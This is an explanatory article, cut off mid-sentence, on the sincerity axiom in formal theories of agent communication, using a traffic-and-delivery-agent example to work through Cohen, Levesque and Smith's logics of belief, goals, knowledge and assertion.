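# The Sincerity Axiom in Agent Communication: Trusting Agents That Can Be Mistaken but Not Insincere

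## Agents, beliefs, goals and messages

The sincerity axiom is the assumption, in theories of communication between artificial agents, that whenever an agent wants another agent to believe a proposition, it also wants that agent to know the proposition. In this literature, an agent is a program or person that a theorist describes as having beliefs and goals and acting on them. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined this kind of sincerity in *Speech Acts and Rationality* (1985) while explaining how requests work. Ira Smith and Cohen assumed it of every agent in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996).

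Suppose a city has two programs, a traffic agent that collects readings from road sensors and a delivery agent that plans the route of a van. The van has to cross a river, and the traffic agent sends the delivery agent a message that the bridge is open to traffic. The traffic agent is the sender, written x in formulas, and the delivery agent is the receiver, y. The letter p stands for the proposition that the bridge is open. Whether the delivery agent should send the van depends on what such a message means, and in the early 1990s two programmers could easily have disagreed about that.

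### Why designers wanted fixed meanings

An agent communication language is a set of message types with defined meanings. The most developed one in the mid-1990s was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. The FIPA standard came later. A KQML message combined a type, such as telling or asking, with content written in any language the designers chose, for example the database language SQL. Designers could also add their own message types.

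Smith and Cohen objected that KQML had no precise semantics. Designers could not be sure that they all read a message type the same way, and anyone who added a type had nothing to guide them. Suppose two firms each include a message type for telling. In one firm's programs, telling might mean only that a sentence is in the sender's database. In the other's, it might mean that the sender vouches for the sentence and wants the receiver to rely on it. The van could then end up at a closed bridge even though each program did what its designers intended.

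Cohen and Levesque had made the same complaint earlier. By 1985, researchers had built several prototype systems that planned what to say and inferred what the user wanted, but nobody had properly specified the theory behind them. Without that theory, a designer could describe what a system should do only by pointing to what it did, and so had no basis for calling a strange reply a mistake.

Beliefs and goals offered a vocabulary for stating it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the general strategy the intentional stance, which Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, describe as interpreting an entity's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent. Using this vocabulary does not commit anyone to the view that programs have an inner life. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe a system's beliefs simply as its informational state, and its desires and intentions as its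 motivational and deliberative states. The traffic agent's informational state is whatever it has on record about the roads and acts on. Smith and Cohen also had a practical reason, since they expected people to work alongside the programs, handing them tasks and doing some of the work themselves. They therefore wanted the programs' messages to serve the same purposes as human requests, promises and refusals, which philosophers already had a theory of.

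### Speech acts

The theory begins with J. L. Austin, a British philosopher who observed that people do things by speaking. Someone with the right authority who says "I hereby appoint you" makes an appointment rather than reporting one. Austin distinguished two ways such acts go wrong, which he called misfires and abuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives an example of each. A passer-by who declares that a liner is now the *Noam Chomsky* has not named it, because they lack the authority, so the act is a misfire. A person who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise, but an insincere one, which is an abuse.

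John Searle, an American philosopher, turned these observations into explicit conditions for each type of act. His sincerity condition for an assertion is that the speaker believes what they assert. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle adds that whoever asserts p expresses the belief that p, even if they do not have it. That is why "I state that p but do not believe that p" sounds odd, although it is not a contradiction. An insincere assertion is therefore still an assertion, and it can look the same as a sincere one. For example, the traffic agent's message that the bridge is open reads the same even if its own records list the bridge as closed. Searle's condition concerns only what the speaker believes, whereas the sincerity axiom concerns what the sender wants the receiver to believe, so a message can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

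Paul Grice, another British philosopher, gave an account of what it is to mean something. His example in *Meaning* (1957) is three rings on a bus's bell, which mean that the bus is full. From this one can conclude that somebody, presumably the conductor, meant that by ringing. *Grice on Meaning*, a set of University of Washington course notes, breaks his analysis into three intentions. The speaker intends the audience to believe p, to recognise that intention, and to believe p because of that recognition. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, illustrate the idea with a slammed door. A door that slams after an accidental shove communicates nothing. A slam communicates anger only if the slammer wanted the other person to see that it was meant for them, and the other person does see it.

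Cohen and Perrault then brought these ideas into computing. They treated a speech act as a step in a plan, with conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. Before a speaker informs a hearer of p, the speaker must believe p. Afterwards, the hearer believes that the speaker believes p. The hearer comes to believe p only through a separate step, CONVINCE, because a speaker can inform a hearer who declines to believe p. This step was admittedly crude, since it required only that the hearer think the speaker believes p. Cohen and Perrault noticed that a liar who persuaded a hearer of p could then come to believe it too, because the hearer now seemed to believe it. Smith and Cohen kept the two steps separate. They treated an assertion as an attempt to make the receiver believe that the sender believes p. As in Grice, the attempt works through the receiver's recognising what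 the sender is trying to do.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Proving anything about such messages requires a definition of belief, which logicians usually give in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be. For the bridge, two worlds are enough to start with, one in which it is open and one in which it is closed. If only the open-bridge world is compatible with what the delivery agent believes, the agent believes that the bridge is open, and likewise for the closed-bridge world. If both worlds are compatible with what it believes, it has no belief either way, and a message that it accepts will rule one of them out.

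The general definition follows the same pattern. BEL x p is true when p is true in every world compatible with what x believes. The real world need not be among them. With the bridge in fact closed, the delivery agent's only compatible world may still be the one in which it is open, and the agent is then mistaken. Knowledge excludes that case. In 1985 Cohen and Levesque defined KNOW x p as

p ∧ BEL x p

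where ∧ means "and". An agent knows p, in this theory, if p is true and the agent believes it. The definition does not ask for evidence or justification, so a lucky guess counts.

Three assumptions govern belief. With ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", Meyer and colleagues write them out in much this way:

- BEL x p → ¬BEL x ¬p. An agent's beliefs are consistent, which comes to saying that at least one world is compatible with them.
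- BEL x p → BEL x (BEL x p). An agent that believes p believes that it does.
- ¬BEL x p → BEL x (¬BEL x p). An agent that does not believe p believes that it does not.

Together these assumptions make an agent right about what it does and does not believe, a property called introspection. Suppose the traffic agent believed that it believed p, but did not believe p. By the third assumption, it would also believe that it did not believe p. It would then hold two contradictory beliefs, which the first assumption forbids. Logicians call the resulting system KD45, or "weak S5". The full system S5 adds that whatever an agent believes is true, so its agents cannot be mistaken.

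Under this definition, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however remote, because those consequences are also true in all the worlds compatible with its beliefs. No program or person does this, but Cohen and Levesque accepted the idealisation for the time being. They explained that their operators describe what is implicit in an agent's beliefs, not what it actively has in mind.

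This is easier to accept once one sees that the logic is a tool for the designer, who uses it to state how a program should behave and to work out what would follow if it did. A real traffic agent might be a few hundred lines of code and a table of bridges. It contains no possible worlds and proves no theorems about belief. Smith and Cohen call their framework a specification rather than a set of formulas for agents to manipulate. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque likewise offer their principles as specifications for artificial agents, and also as an approximate theory of human action. No proof inside the logic can show whether a particular program fits the specification.

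### Beliefs about beliefs

After the traffic agent's message, the delivery agent may believe that the traffic agent believes the bridge is open, written BEL y (BEL x p). Two worlds are no longer enough to represent this, because each world must now specify both the state of the bridge and what each agent believes in that world. The formula is true when, in every world compatible with what the delivery agent believes, the traffic agent believes that the bridge is open.

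Cohen and Perrault counted the layers of nested belief that conversation requires and found no necessary limit. An agent needs two layers to handle a disagreement: its own belief about the other agent's belief. A successful liar needs three, since the liar believes that the hearer believes that the liar believes the false statement. A hearer who suspects the lie needs four.

Two agents mutually believe p when both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, each believes that the other believes that, and so on without end. Cohen and Levesque often use a one-sided version, which is what y takes to be mutually believed between y and x. For example, the delivery agent can take it as common ground that the bridge is open while the traffic agent does not, perhaps because the traffic agent doesn't know whether its message arrived. Although the definition is endless, Cohen had shown in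 1978 how a program could represent beliefs about mutual belief in finite form.

### Goals and realism

The operator for goals is defined like the one for belief. GOAL x p is true when p is true in every world that x has chosen to aim for. Cohen and Levesque deliberately left out an operator for wanting, because desires can conflict. The delivery agent may have reason both to get the van across by nine and to keep it off the only road that gets there by nine. It resolves that conflict before it settles on what to aim for, so its goals, unlike its desires, are consistent, meaning that at least one world satisfies them all. The theory also assumes that an agent is right about its own goals, just as it is right about its own beliefs.

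Goals and beliefs meet in an assumption that goes by the name of realism. Cohen and Levesque, in *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory* (1990), state it as

BEL x p → GOAL x p

Their reason is that agents choose among worlds compatible with their beliefs. If p is true in every world an agent thinks possible, it is true in every world the agent chooses.

GOAL covers whatever holds throughout the chosen worlds, including what the agent merely accepts as unavoidable. Under the formula, a delivery agent that believes the bridge is closed at eight this morning therefore has the goal that it is closed at eight this morning, which would be absurd in the everyday sense of "goal". Some later authors have changed the word for this reason or a similar one. Meyer and colleagues speak of realistic preference, and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*,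 write CHOOSE. Realism still lets an agent aim for change, because a world in this theory is a whole course of events. The delivery agent can aim for a world in which the bridge is closed at eight and opens at noon, provided it does not believe that the bridge will stay closed. In 1985 Cohen and Levesque had made a weaker assumption, under which an agent had to accept something as a goal only if it believed that it would hold no matter what happened. The stronger version is the one that matters for sincerity, because it lets one infer from any belief of the sender's a fact about the worlds the sender is aiming for.

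Belief and goal operators can also sit inside one another, as in the formula on which the sincerity axiom builds:

GOAL x (BEL y p)

The formula means that the traffic agent (x) wants the delivery agent (y) to believe that the bridge is open (p). GOAL x refers to every world the traffic agent has chosen to aim for, and BEL y refers to every world compatible with what the delivery agent believes in those chosen worlds. The formula is true if the bridge is open in all the worlds that BEL y refers to. It restricts what the delivery agent believes in the chosen worlds, but not whether the bridge is open in them. A traffic agent can therefore satisfy it whether it aims for worlds in which the van gets across or worlds in which the van sets off towards a closed bridge.

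## The sincerity axiom and what it forbids

If a traffic agent wants a delivery agent to believe that a bridge is open, the sincerity axiom forbids the traffic agent from aiming for worlds in which the bridge is closed and the van sets off towards it. In 1985, sincerity was a property an agent could have or lack. By 1996, it had become an assumption about every agent in the theory, and its formula had also changed.

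### Sincerity as a property

Cohen and Levesque called an agent x sincere with respect to a proposition p, written SINCERE x p, when this holds:

(GOAL x (BEL y p)) → (GOAL x (KNOW y p))

Any true belief counts as knowledge here, so the right-hand side adds only one thing to the left. In every world x is aiming for, y already believes p, and sincerity requires that p also be true in those worlds. The condition therefore comes to

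GOAL x (BEL y p) → GOAL x p

A traffic agent that wants the delivery agent to believe the bridge is open must also aim for the bridge to be open. The axiom would be stricter if knowledge were defined to require evidence as well as truth.

Because sincerity is defined relative to a proposition, the traffic agent could be sincere about bridges and insincere about tolls. Cohen and Levesque listed sincerity alongside two other properties of cooperative agents. If another agent wants a helpful agent to do something, the helpful agent adopts that goal unless it conflicts with one of its own. An agent treats another as the expert on a proposition p if it adopts whatever it thinks the other believes about p. They admitted that all three definitions were simplistic and hoped refined versions would yield a formal account of Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation.

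Deriving a request from an imperative requires the sincerity axiom. Suppose the traffic agent sends the delivery agent the instruction "take the north road". In the 1985 theory, the delivery agent then takes it as common ground that the traffic agent wants it to believe that the traffic agent has a particular goal, namely that the delivery agent commit itself to the north road. Without the axiom, it doesn't follow that the traffic agent really has this goal. Under the axiom, if the traffic agent wants the delivery agent to believe that it has the goal, it wants the delivery agent to know this. Only truths can be known, so the traffic agent has the goal in every world it is aiming for. In this theory, an agent that aims to have a goal already has it, so the traffic agent really does have the goal.

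Some imperatives are not requests, and the possibility that an agent is insincere helps explain why. The 1985 paper's example is "go jump in the lake". Suppose both parties know that the lake is freezing, or that the hearer is wearing their best suit. Nobody forms the goal of bringing about something so objectionable, so both know that the speaker does not want the hearer to jump. The imperative still has its usual effect, which is to present the speaker as wanting the hearer to believe that the speaker wants them to jump. The left-hand side of the definition of sincerity is then true and the right-hand side false, so the speaker is not sincere and the hearer has no grounds for treating the words as a request.

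The definition gives the right result here, but it puts the joker in the same class as the liar. Cohen and Levesque conclude only that the speaker is "insincere or not serious", and they leave open what else a hearer might infer, for instance from tone of voice. Part of the trouble is that the 1985 theory attributes the goal of being believed to anyone who utters an imperative in front of an attentive hearer, and a joker does not have that goal.

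In 1990 Cohen and Levesque weakened this link to a default. Someone who observes an utterance concludes that the speaker wanted the addressee to know the speaker's state of mind, unless the observer already believes otherwise. A hearer who knows about the freezing lake doesn't draw this conclusion, so has no contradiction to resolve.

### Sincerity as an assumption about every agent

Smith and Cohen took another course in 1996. Their formula holds for every agent x and every event e:

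GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(BEL y p)?) → GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(KNOW y p)?)

HAPPENS x e means that e happens next and x does it. The question mark turns a proposition into a test, so "e;(BEL y p)?" means "e occurs, after which y believes p". Under the axiom, if x has the goal of doing e so that y then believes p, x also has the goal of doing e so that y then knows p. For the bridge, e is sending the message.

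The event narrows the scope of the condition. The 1985 formula applies however y's belief comes about, while the 1996 formula applies only to a belief that y would hold after x itself has done something, whether sending a message or taking any other action. The 1996 formula also specifies that p must be true at the end of the event.

The larger change is that the formula becomes an axiom, so every agent is assumed to be sincere. Smith and Cohen saw communication as a way for agents to build teams whose members are committed to a shared task and to keeping each other informed about it. They wanted to prove that an agent that makes a request has already taken on its side of that commitment. By their definition, a requester is trying to make the other agent believe that it has the commitment. The axiom let them conclude that the requester does have it. Without the axiom, anyone using this result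 would have to add sincerity as a condition each time.

Smith and Cohen take the assumption to mean that "no agent wants another agent to believe a proposition falsely". They infer that agents can and do trust one another, so a receiver may assume that any message was sent in good faith. They add that agents can still have mistaken beliefs and send messages that reflect them.

Agents trust one another because sincerity is a law of the logic. Such a law holds in every world that the theory allows, and so in every world compatible with what the delivery agent believes. The delivery agent therefore believes that the traffic agent is sincere, without having looked at its record. The 1985 proof about requests needed a separate condition that the hearer takes the speaker's sincerity to be common ground. Making sincerity a law removes the need for that condition, but it also prevents agents from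 suspecting one another of insincerity. A delivery agent that believed the traffic agent was insincere would have inconsistent beliefs, which the logic does not allow.

This assumption may be acceptable for a designer who writes all the programs in a system, but it is harder to justify when the programs come from competing firms. Smith and Cohen say in a footnote that one can model situations where the assumption does not hold, but their proofs about requests and assertions depend on it.

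### Why a sincere agent cannot spread what it believes false

Suppose the traffic agent believes that the bridge is closed. If it is sincere, it cannot have the goal of making the delivery agent believe that the bridge is open. To prove this without considering timing yet, assume that the message has no effect on the bridge and that nothing else changes while the message travels. As before, p is the proposition that the bridge is open.

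1. BEL x ¬p. The traffic agent believes that the bridge is closed.
2. GOAL x ¬p. By realism, whatever an agent believes is true in every world it has chosen, so the bridge is closed in all of them.
3. GOAL x (BEL y p). Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that the traffic agent wants the delivery agent to believe that the bridge is open.
4. GOAL x (KNOW y p). This follows from step 3 by the sincerity axiom.
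5. GOAL x p. The delivery agent can know that the bridge is open only in worlds where it is open, so the bridge is open in every chosen world.

By steps 2 and 5, the bridge is both closed and open in every chosen world. No world is like that, and an agent's goals are consistent, which means that it has chosen at least one world. The supposition in step 3 is therefore false. In general,

BEL x ¬p → ¬GOAL x (BEL y p)

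The proof needs all three of its assumptions. Without the axiom, the traffic agent could aim for worlds in which the bridge is closed but the delivery agent thinks it is open. Without realism, the traffic agent could believe that the bridge is closed and still aim only for worlds in which it is open. It could then want the delivery agent to believe that the bridge is open without violating the axiom.

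Consistency is easier to overlook. An agent with no chosen worlds would have every goal at once, because any claim about all of its chosen worlds would be trivially true. It would want the delivery agent to believe a falsehood and also want it to know that falsehood, so the axiom would hold without ruling anything out. In their 1990 paper on performatives, Cohen and Levesque describe the logic of goals as system K, the weakest of the standard systems, which does not by itself rule out such an agent. Creel and colleagues, restating the full theory of intention, rule it out by requiring that the agent always have a world to choose.

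The full prohibition needs the stronger realism of 1990. In 1985, Cohen and Levesque used a weaker link between belief and goals, which covers only what an agent believes will hold whatever anyone does, so the proof rules out less. An agent also never adopts a goal that it believes impossible. A sincere agent that wants y to believe p still has p as a goal, so it cannot believe that p will be false whatever happens, but it may believe that p is false at present. For example, a traffic agent that believes the bridge was closed at eight this morning cannot, at noon, want the delivery agent to believe that it was open at eight, since nothing can now change that. If it believes only that the bridge is closed at the moment, and that someone could still open it, then wanting the delivery agent to believe that the bridge is open does not contradict the 1985 assumptions.

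The proof does not depend on whether the bridge is actually open. If the traffic agent believes that an open bridge is closed because of a faulty sensor, sincerity prevents it from aiming to make the delivery agent believe that the bridge is open, even though it is. If the fault instead makes it believe that a closed bridge is open, it can sincerely try to convince the delivery agent of this falsehood. GOAL also covers what an agent merely accepts as unavoidable, so the result applies to false beliefs that the sender foresees as side effects as well as to deliberate deception.

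### A sender with no opinion

An agent that believes p cannot violate the axiom with respect to p. By realism, p is true in all its chosen worlds, so if it wants another agent to believe p, it wants that agent to know p. The axiom forbids an agent that believes p is false from wanting others to believe p. The remaining case is an agent that has no opinion about p.

Suppose the sensor on the bridge failed overnight. The traffic agent has one old reading that shows the bridge as open, but does not rely on it. Its beliefs allow for either an open or a closed bridge. It wants the van to get across, so it aims only for the world in which the bridge is open. It forwards the old reading without endorsing it. The delivery agent, which takes sensor readings at face value, concludes that the bridge is open.

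Two worlds are enough to model this. In both of them, the traffic agent forwards the reading and the bridge stays as it is.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the bridge | open | closed |
| Compatible with the traffic agent's beliefs? | yes | yes |
| Chosen by the traffic agent? | yes | no |
| World that the delivery agent thinks it is in, after the message | World 1 | World 1 |

The traffic agent has no belief about whether the bridge is open, because the bridge is open in one of its compatible worlds and closed in the other. But it has the goal that the delivery agent believe the bridge is open, since the delivery agent believes this in World 1, the only chosen world. The bridge is open in World 1, so the delivery agent's belief there is knowledge. The traffic agent therefore wants the delivery agent to know that the bridge is open, as the axiom requires.

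The axiom covers every proposition, so we also have to check propositions that aren't about the bridge. In World 1, after the message, the only world compatible with the delivery agent's beliefs is World 1, so everything it believes there is true. Therefore, if the traffic agent wants the delivery agent to believe something, it also wants the delivery agent to know it. The delivery agent sends no messages, so it isn't trying to make anyone believe anything.

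The other assumptions hold too. In *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) treat an agent's preferred worlds as a subset of the worlds compatible with its beliefs, which is the realism assumption. Here the traffic agent prefers only World 1, and its beliefs are compatible with Worlds 1 and 2, so realism holds. Its set of preferred worlds is not empty, so its goals are consistent. Each agent's compatible worlds and the traffic agent's preferred worlds are the same in both worlds, so the agents are right about their own beliefs and goals.

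The model does not determine which of the two worlds is the real one. If it is World 2, the van sets off towards a closed bridge because of a message from a sender that met every condition of the theory but did not know whether the bridge was open. The fault lies in what the theory allows an agent to choose. Herzig and Lorini interpret choice as preference, without degrees or rankings, and an agent may choose any non-empty set of compatible worlds. It can therefore exclude a world because it dislikes that world, even if it has no influence over whether that world is the real one.

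The axiom does restrict this sender to some extent. Suppose the traffic agent wants the delivery agent to believe that the bridge is open but does not mind whether it is. Its chosen worlds then include both World 1 and World 2. The delivery agent believes that the bridge is open in both worlds, so the traffic agent wants it to believe this. But the traffic agent does not want it to *know* this, because the bridge is closed in World 2. The traffic agent therefore violates the axiom, even though it is not exactly trying to make the delivery agent believe something false. The formula is thus stricter than Smith and Cohen's explanation of it. Yet this indifferent sender has the same beliefs and forwards the same reading as the hopeful one, and differs only in not hoping that the bridge is open.

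A designer could close the gap with a stricter rule, under which an agent may aim to make others believe only what it believes itself:

GOAL x (BEL y p) → BEL x p

Given realism, this rule implies the sincerity axiom, because everything x believes holds in all of x's chosen worlds. The two-world model shows that the axiom does not imply the rule.

The stricter rule would also forbid some harmless plans. Suppose the traffic agent operates the bridge and intends to raise the barrier by nine, but the motor sometimes jams, so the agent does not yet believe that the bridge will be open. It wants the bridge to be open at nine and the delivery agent to believe at nine that it is open. The axiom allows this combination of goals, but the stricter rule forbids it, even though the traffic agent is working to make the belief true. To distinguish this agent from the one that merely hopes, a rule would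 have to consider what each can bring about, and neither formula does.

### Messages that change what they describe

So far the message has left the bridge unchanged, but some messages change what they describe. Suppose the van needs a crossing slot at nine, and both agents follow the rule that a slot becomes reserved when the traffic agent sends a notice of reservation. Before sending the notice, the traffic agent correctly believes the slot is free, but it wants the delivery agent to believe afterward that the slot is reserved. This can look like an attempt to spread something the sender believes is false.

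The 1996 formula allows it, because it tests p at the end of the event. In every world the traffic agent is aiming for, the slot is free before the notice and reserved after it, so the delivery agent's belief is true from the moment it is due to begin. This is consistent with realism, because the traffic agent's belief that the slot is free *now* constrains only the present moment of its chosen worlds. The 1985 formula contains no event, so it cannot distinguish the moment before the notice from the moment after it.

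With times included, x cannot have the goal of doing e so that y then believes p, if x believes that p will be false after e. The proof is the same as before. By realism, p is false after e in every chosen world, but by the axiom it is true there, which is a contradiction. What x believes about p before e matters only as evidence of whether p will be true afterwards.

In *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory*, Cohen and Levesque had met the same problem in ordinary speech. A performative is an utterance, such as "I request you to open the door", that becomes true by being uttered. Just before speaking, the speaker has not made the request and does not believe that they have, so a theory based only on the speaker's prior beliefs would make every performative fail. Cohen and Levesque looked instead at what the speaker wanted the hearer to know afterwards. Some performatives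 also depend on an institution. A ship's captain can marry a couple by pronouncing them married only because an institution gives the captain's words that effect. The reservation notice is of this kind, since it works only under a rule that both agents accept.

A message can also make its own content false. Suppose the traffic agent has sent nothing all day and now composes the message "you have received no message from me today". This is true only until the delivery agent receives it. A traffic agent that understands this cannot sincerely aim for the delivery agent to believe the message afterwards. It can aim for the delivery agent to believe that it had received none *before* this one, because that stays true. Smith and Cohen make a related reservation about assertions. From an assertion, they first derive that the sender believed its content just before making it. To conclude that the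 sender still believes it, they have to assume that making the assertion did not change whether its content was true, and that beliefs persist unless something changes them.

The formula requires the receiver to have the belief when the event ends. If a message spends ten minutes in a queue, the bridge may close before the receiver reads it. A designer has to either count delivery as part of the event or put a time in the content, as in "the bridge is open at nine". With a time in the content, the delay no longer affects whether p is true.

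### Aims and statements

The sincerity axiom governs an agent's aims. Many people would expect a simpler principle about its statements, namely that it should assert only what it believes. That principle is close to Searle's condition for a sincere assertion.

Suppose an engineer measures the network's speed by having the traffic agent send "the bridge is open" a hundred times to a delivery agent set to discard the messages. If the traffic agent has the bridge on record as closed, it doesn't believe what it is sending. The messages break the simple rule if it covers anything in the form of a statement, but they don't break the axiom, because the traffic agent isn't trying to make anyone believe that the bridge is open.

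Suppose the traffic agent controls a lamp beside the road, and the van's camera reads a green lamp as a sign that the bridge is open. The traffic agent believes the bridge is closed but turns the lamp green so that the delivery agent will conclude it is open. The simple rule does not apply, because the traffic agent has asserted nothing. The axiom covers any event by which one agent means to affect another's beliefs, and it excludes this one. It also excludes using a true statement to make the receiver believe something else that the sender believes is false, although the simple rule permits this.

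The reservation notice shows that the two principles differ in timing. If "what you believe" means what the sender believes before it speaks, the simple rule forbids the notice and permits "you have received no message from me today". The axiom permits the notice and forbids the other message. One could repair the rule by requiring the sender to expect the message to be true after sending it, but the rule would then treat time as the axiom does.

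The principles agree again under Smith and Cohen's definition of an assertion as an attempt to make the receiver believe that the sender believes p. The engineer's transmissions are then not assertions. The traffic agent with the failed sensor cannot assert that the bridge is open. It has no opinion about the bridge, but by introspection it believes that it does not believe the bridge is open. To assert that the bridge is open, it would have to try to make the delivery agent believe that it does believe this, and the proof above rules out trying to make others believe what one believes false. It could forward the reading only because it did not present the reading as its own view. For assertions defined this way, "assert only what you believe" follows from the sincerity axiom, so a designer who adopts the axiom does not need to add it as a separate rule.

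## The difference between believing and knowing

The rule "assert only what you believe" concerns only belief, whereas the sincerity axiom also requires a sender to want the receiver to *know* something. Smith and Cohen's theory defines knowledge in a way that lets the sender want this without caring about the receiver's evidence, so the requirement is less demanding than it sounds.

### What the word "know" adds

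Smith and Cohen do not write out a definition of KNOW. They describe it as standard and refer to earlier work by Cohen and Levesque, in which it means true belief. Substituting p ∧ BEL y p for KNOW y p therefore simplifies the 1996 axiom in the same way as the 1985 one, to

GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(BEL y p)?) → GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;p?)

KNOW has dropped out, so the traffic agent need not care why the delivery agent believes that the bridge is open.

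Cohen and Levesque also use KNOW to separate informing from asserting. Someone who asserts p wants to make it public that they believe p, while someone who informs another person of p wants that person to know p.

### Why a mistaken agent thinks it knows

An observer can easily tell knowledge from false belief in this theory by checking whether the bridge is open. The agent that holds the belief cannot tell them apart by examining its own beliefs. In this logic, an agent that believes p also believes that it knows p:

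1. BEL x p. Suppose the traffic agent believes that the bridge is open.
2. BEL x (BEL x p). By introspection, it believes that it believes this.
3. BEL x (p ∧ BEL x p). Both statements are true in every world compatible with its beliefs, so their conjunction is too.
4. BEL x (KNOW x p). This is step 3 rewritten using the definition of KNOW.

An agent that believes p also believes that it knows p. The proof uses introspection and the principle that agents believe what follows from their beliefs, both of which are among Cohen and Levesque's axioms of belief. Conversely, an agent that believes it knows p believes p, so the two beliefs are equivalent.

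An agent can be wrong when it believes that it knows something, but not when it believes that it doesn't. If the traffic agent believes that it does not know whether the bridge is open, it is right. If it believed either answer, it would also believe that it knew the answer, and its beliefs would be inconsistent.

The agent also cannot suspect that it holds a false belief it can't identify, because all of its beliefs are true in every world compatible with what it believes. This description does not fit a cautious engineer who trusts each entry in a table of bridges but expects a few to be out of date.

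Suppose a faulty sensor has made the traffic agent believe that a closed bridge is open. It tells the delivery agent that the bridge is open and expects to be believed. Since it expects both that the bridge will be open and that the delivery agent will believe this, it expects the delivery agent to *know* it. If the sensor worked and the bridge were open, the traffic agent could have the same beliefs and goals, including the same beliefs about what it knows.

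Step 2 of the proof is the one most likely to fail in practice. In *Straight talk*, Eriksson (2009) imagines a man, Michael, who mistakenly believes that he likes cherries. When asked, he says "Cherries, yummy". On the view Eriksson calls orthodox, a speech act is sincere only if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses, so Michael isn't sincere, even though he is trying to tell the truth about himself. Programs can also be mistaken about themselves. Suppose the traffic agent plans with one table of bridges but answers questions about its own beliefs from a copy refreshed every hour. Until the next refresh, it may believe that a bridge is open without believing that it believes this. The logic excludes such an agent, so the proof does not apply to it.

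### If knowledge needed more than truth

Most philosophers think knowledge requires more than true belief, since a lucky guess can be true. Justification was the usual extra condition until Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. In each, someone has a true belief and good reasons for it, but the belief is true only by luck.

Suppose, similarly, that the bridge's sensor has worked perfectly for years but jammed on Monday while reading "open". On Thursday the traffic agent checks the sensor and concludes that the bridge is open. The bridge happens to be open, but the reading would have been the same if it were closed. The agent's belief is true, and it has good reason to trust the sensor. Most philosophers would still say that the agent doesn't know the bridge is open, but it does know this by Cohen and Levesque's definition.

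A designer who wanted a stricter notion could add a condition, GROUNDED y p, meaning that y's belief in p rests on good reasons and is not true merely by luck. The axiom would then become

GOAL x (BEL y p) → GOAL x (p ∧ BEL y p ∧ GROUNDED y p)

with the timing left out for simplicity. The sender would have to aim for worlds in which p is true and the receiver has a sound basis for believing it.

Smith and Cohen's results would still hold after the change. Their proof that an assertion reveals what the sender believed uses only one fact about knowledge, that whatever someone knows is true, and their argument about requests needs nothing more. But the proof that an agent thinks it knows whatever it believes would fail at the last step, because the traffic agent could believe that the bridge is open while regarding its own evidence as poor.

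The stricter axiom would not exclude the sender with the jammed sensor, because that traffic agent believes its sensor is working. Realism requires the agent's chosen worlds to be compatible with its beliefs, so the sensor works in all of them. In those worlds, a delivery agent that relies on the message has a well-grounded belief. In reality, the delivery agent's belief is true only by luck. Goals depend on what the sender believes about the world, so no condition inside GOAL can exclude luck that the sender doesn't know about.

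The change matters when the sender knows that the receiver's reasons are bad. Suppose the traffic agent correctly believes, from a working sensor, that the bridge is open. The delivery agent ignores sensor reports but accepts maintenance notices. If it learns that the bridge was repainted last week, it will conclude that the bridge is open today. The traffic agent sends it a true notice of the repainting so that it will reach that conclusion.

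Repainting is no evidence that a bridge is open, but the existing axiom permits the message. The traffic agent believes that the bridge is open, so by realism the delivery agent's conclusion is true in all the worlds it has chosen. The delivery agent also relies on the statement "if the bridge was repainted last week, it is open today". In logic, an "if … then" statement with a true second half is true, so this belief is true as well. (If the delivery agent believed a general rule that repainted bridges are always open, the traffic agent would be foreseeing a false belief, and the axiom would apply to that rule too.)

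The stricter axiom would forbid the message, because the traffic agent foresees that the delivery agent's belief will rest on a bad inference. This has a practical benefit, since a true belief protects the delivery agent this time, but good reasons would also help it on other occasions. Without them, it may read next month of another repainted bridge and drive to it while it is closed.

However, the stricter axiom would also forbid messages that most people would want sent. Suppose a bridge has collapsed, the van is approaching it, and the delivery agent will stop only if given a bad argument. The existing axiom lets the traffic agent give that argument, as long as it creates no false belief. The traffic agent would have to find a better argument in time or let the van drive on under the stricter axiom.

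A designer would also have to define GROUNDED separately, because BEL records which worlds are compatible with an agent's beliefs but not why the agent holds those beliefs. Two delivery agents with the same beliefs have the same compatible worlds, even if one relies on a sensor and the other on a coat of paint.

One could instead require the sender to have good reasons. Eriksson treats sincerity as a communicative virtue that requires a speaker to be properly justified in communicating the state of mind in question. In the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's account of tellings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* summarises, the speaker must know the content and aims to let the hearer know it too. The sincerity axiom shares this aim but does not require the sender to know anything.

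### Rules for proper assertion

Philosophers usually discuss such requirements as rules for assertion. The main proposals are that one should assert only what one knows, only what is true, only what one believes, or only what it is reasonable to believe. A sender that is sincere but mistaken breaks the first two rules, follows the third, and follows the fourth only if its belief was reasonable.

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the knowledge rule. He regards it as part of what assertion is, much as the rules of chess are part of chess. He compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without the authority to give it.

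The best evidence for his rule comes from ordinary conversation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains. People respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?", and a speaker can't properly reply that they never claimed to know. Someone with no idea whether a bridge is open will say "I don't know" when asked, even though the question was about the bridge, not their knowledge. It also seems wrong to state flatly that a particular lottery ticket will lose, however poor its chances, and a natural explanation is that nobody knows this before the draw. *Knowledge Is (Still) the Norm of Assertion* argues more generally that assertion could not play its part in conversation if the rule did not hold.

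Another piece of evidence is a puzzle that the English philosopher G. E. Moore raised about why it is odd to say "The bridge is open, but I don't believe that it is." It sounds just as absurd to say "The bridge is open, but I don't know that it is." Williamson's rule explains both, because a speaker who follows it must know the first half of the sentence, and the second half implies that they don't.

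If knowledge is just true belief, Moore's two sentences are equivalent. Suppose the bridge is open. The traffic agent then fails to know this only if it does not believe it, so

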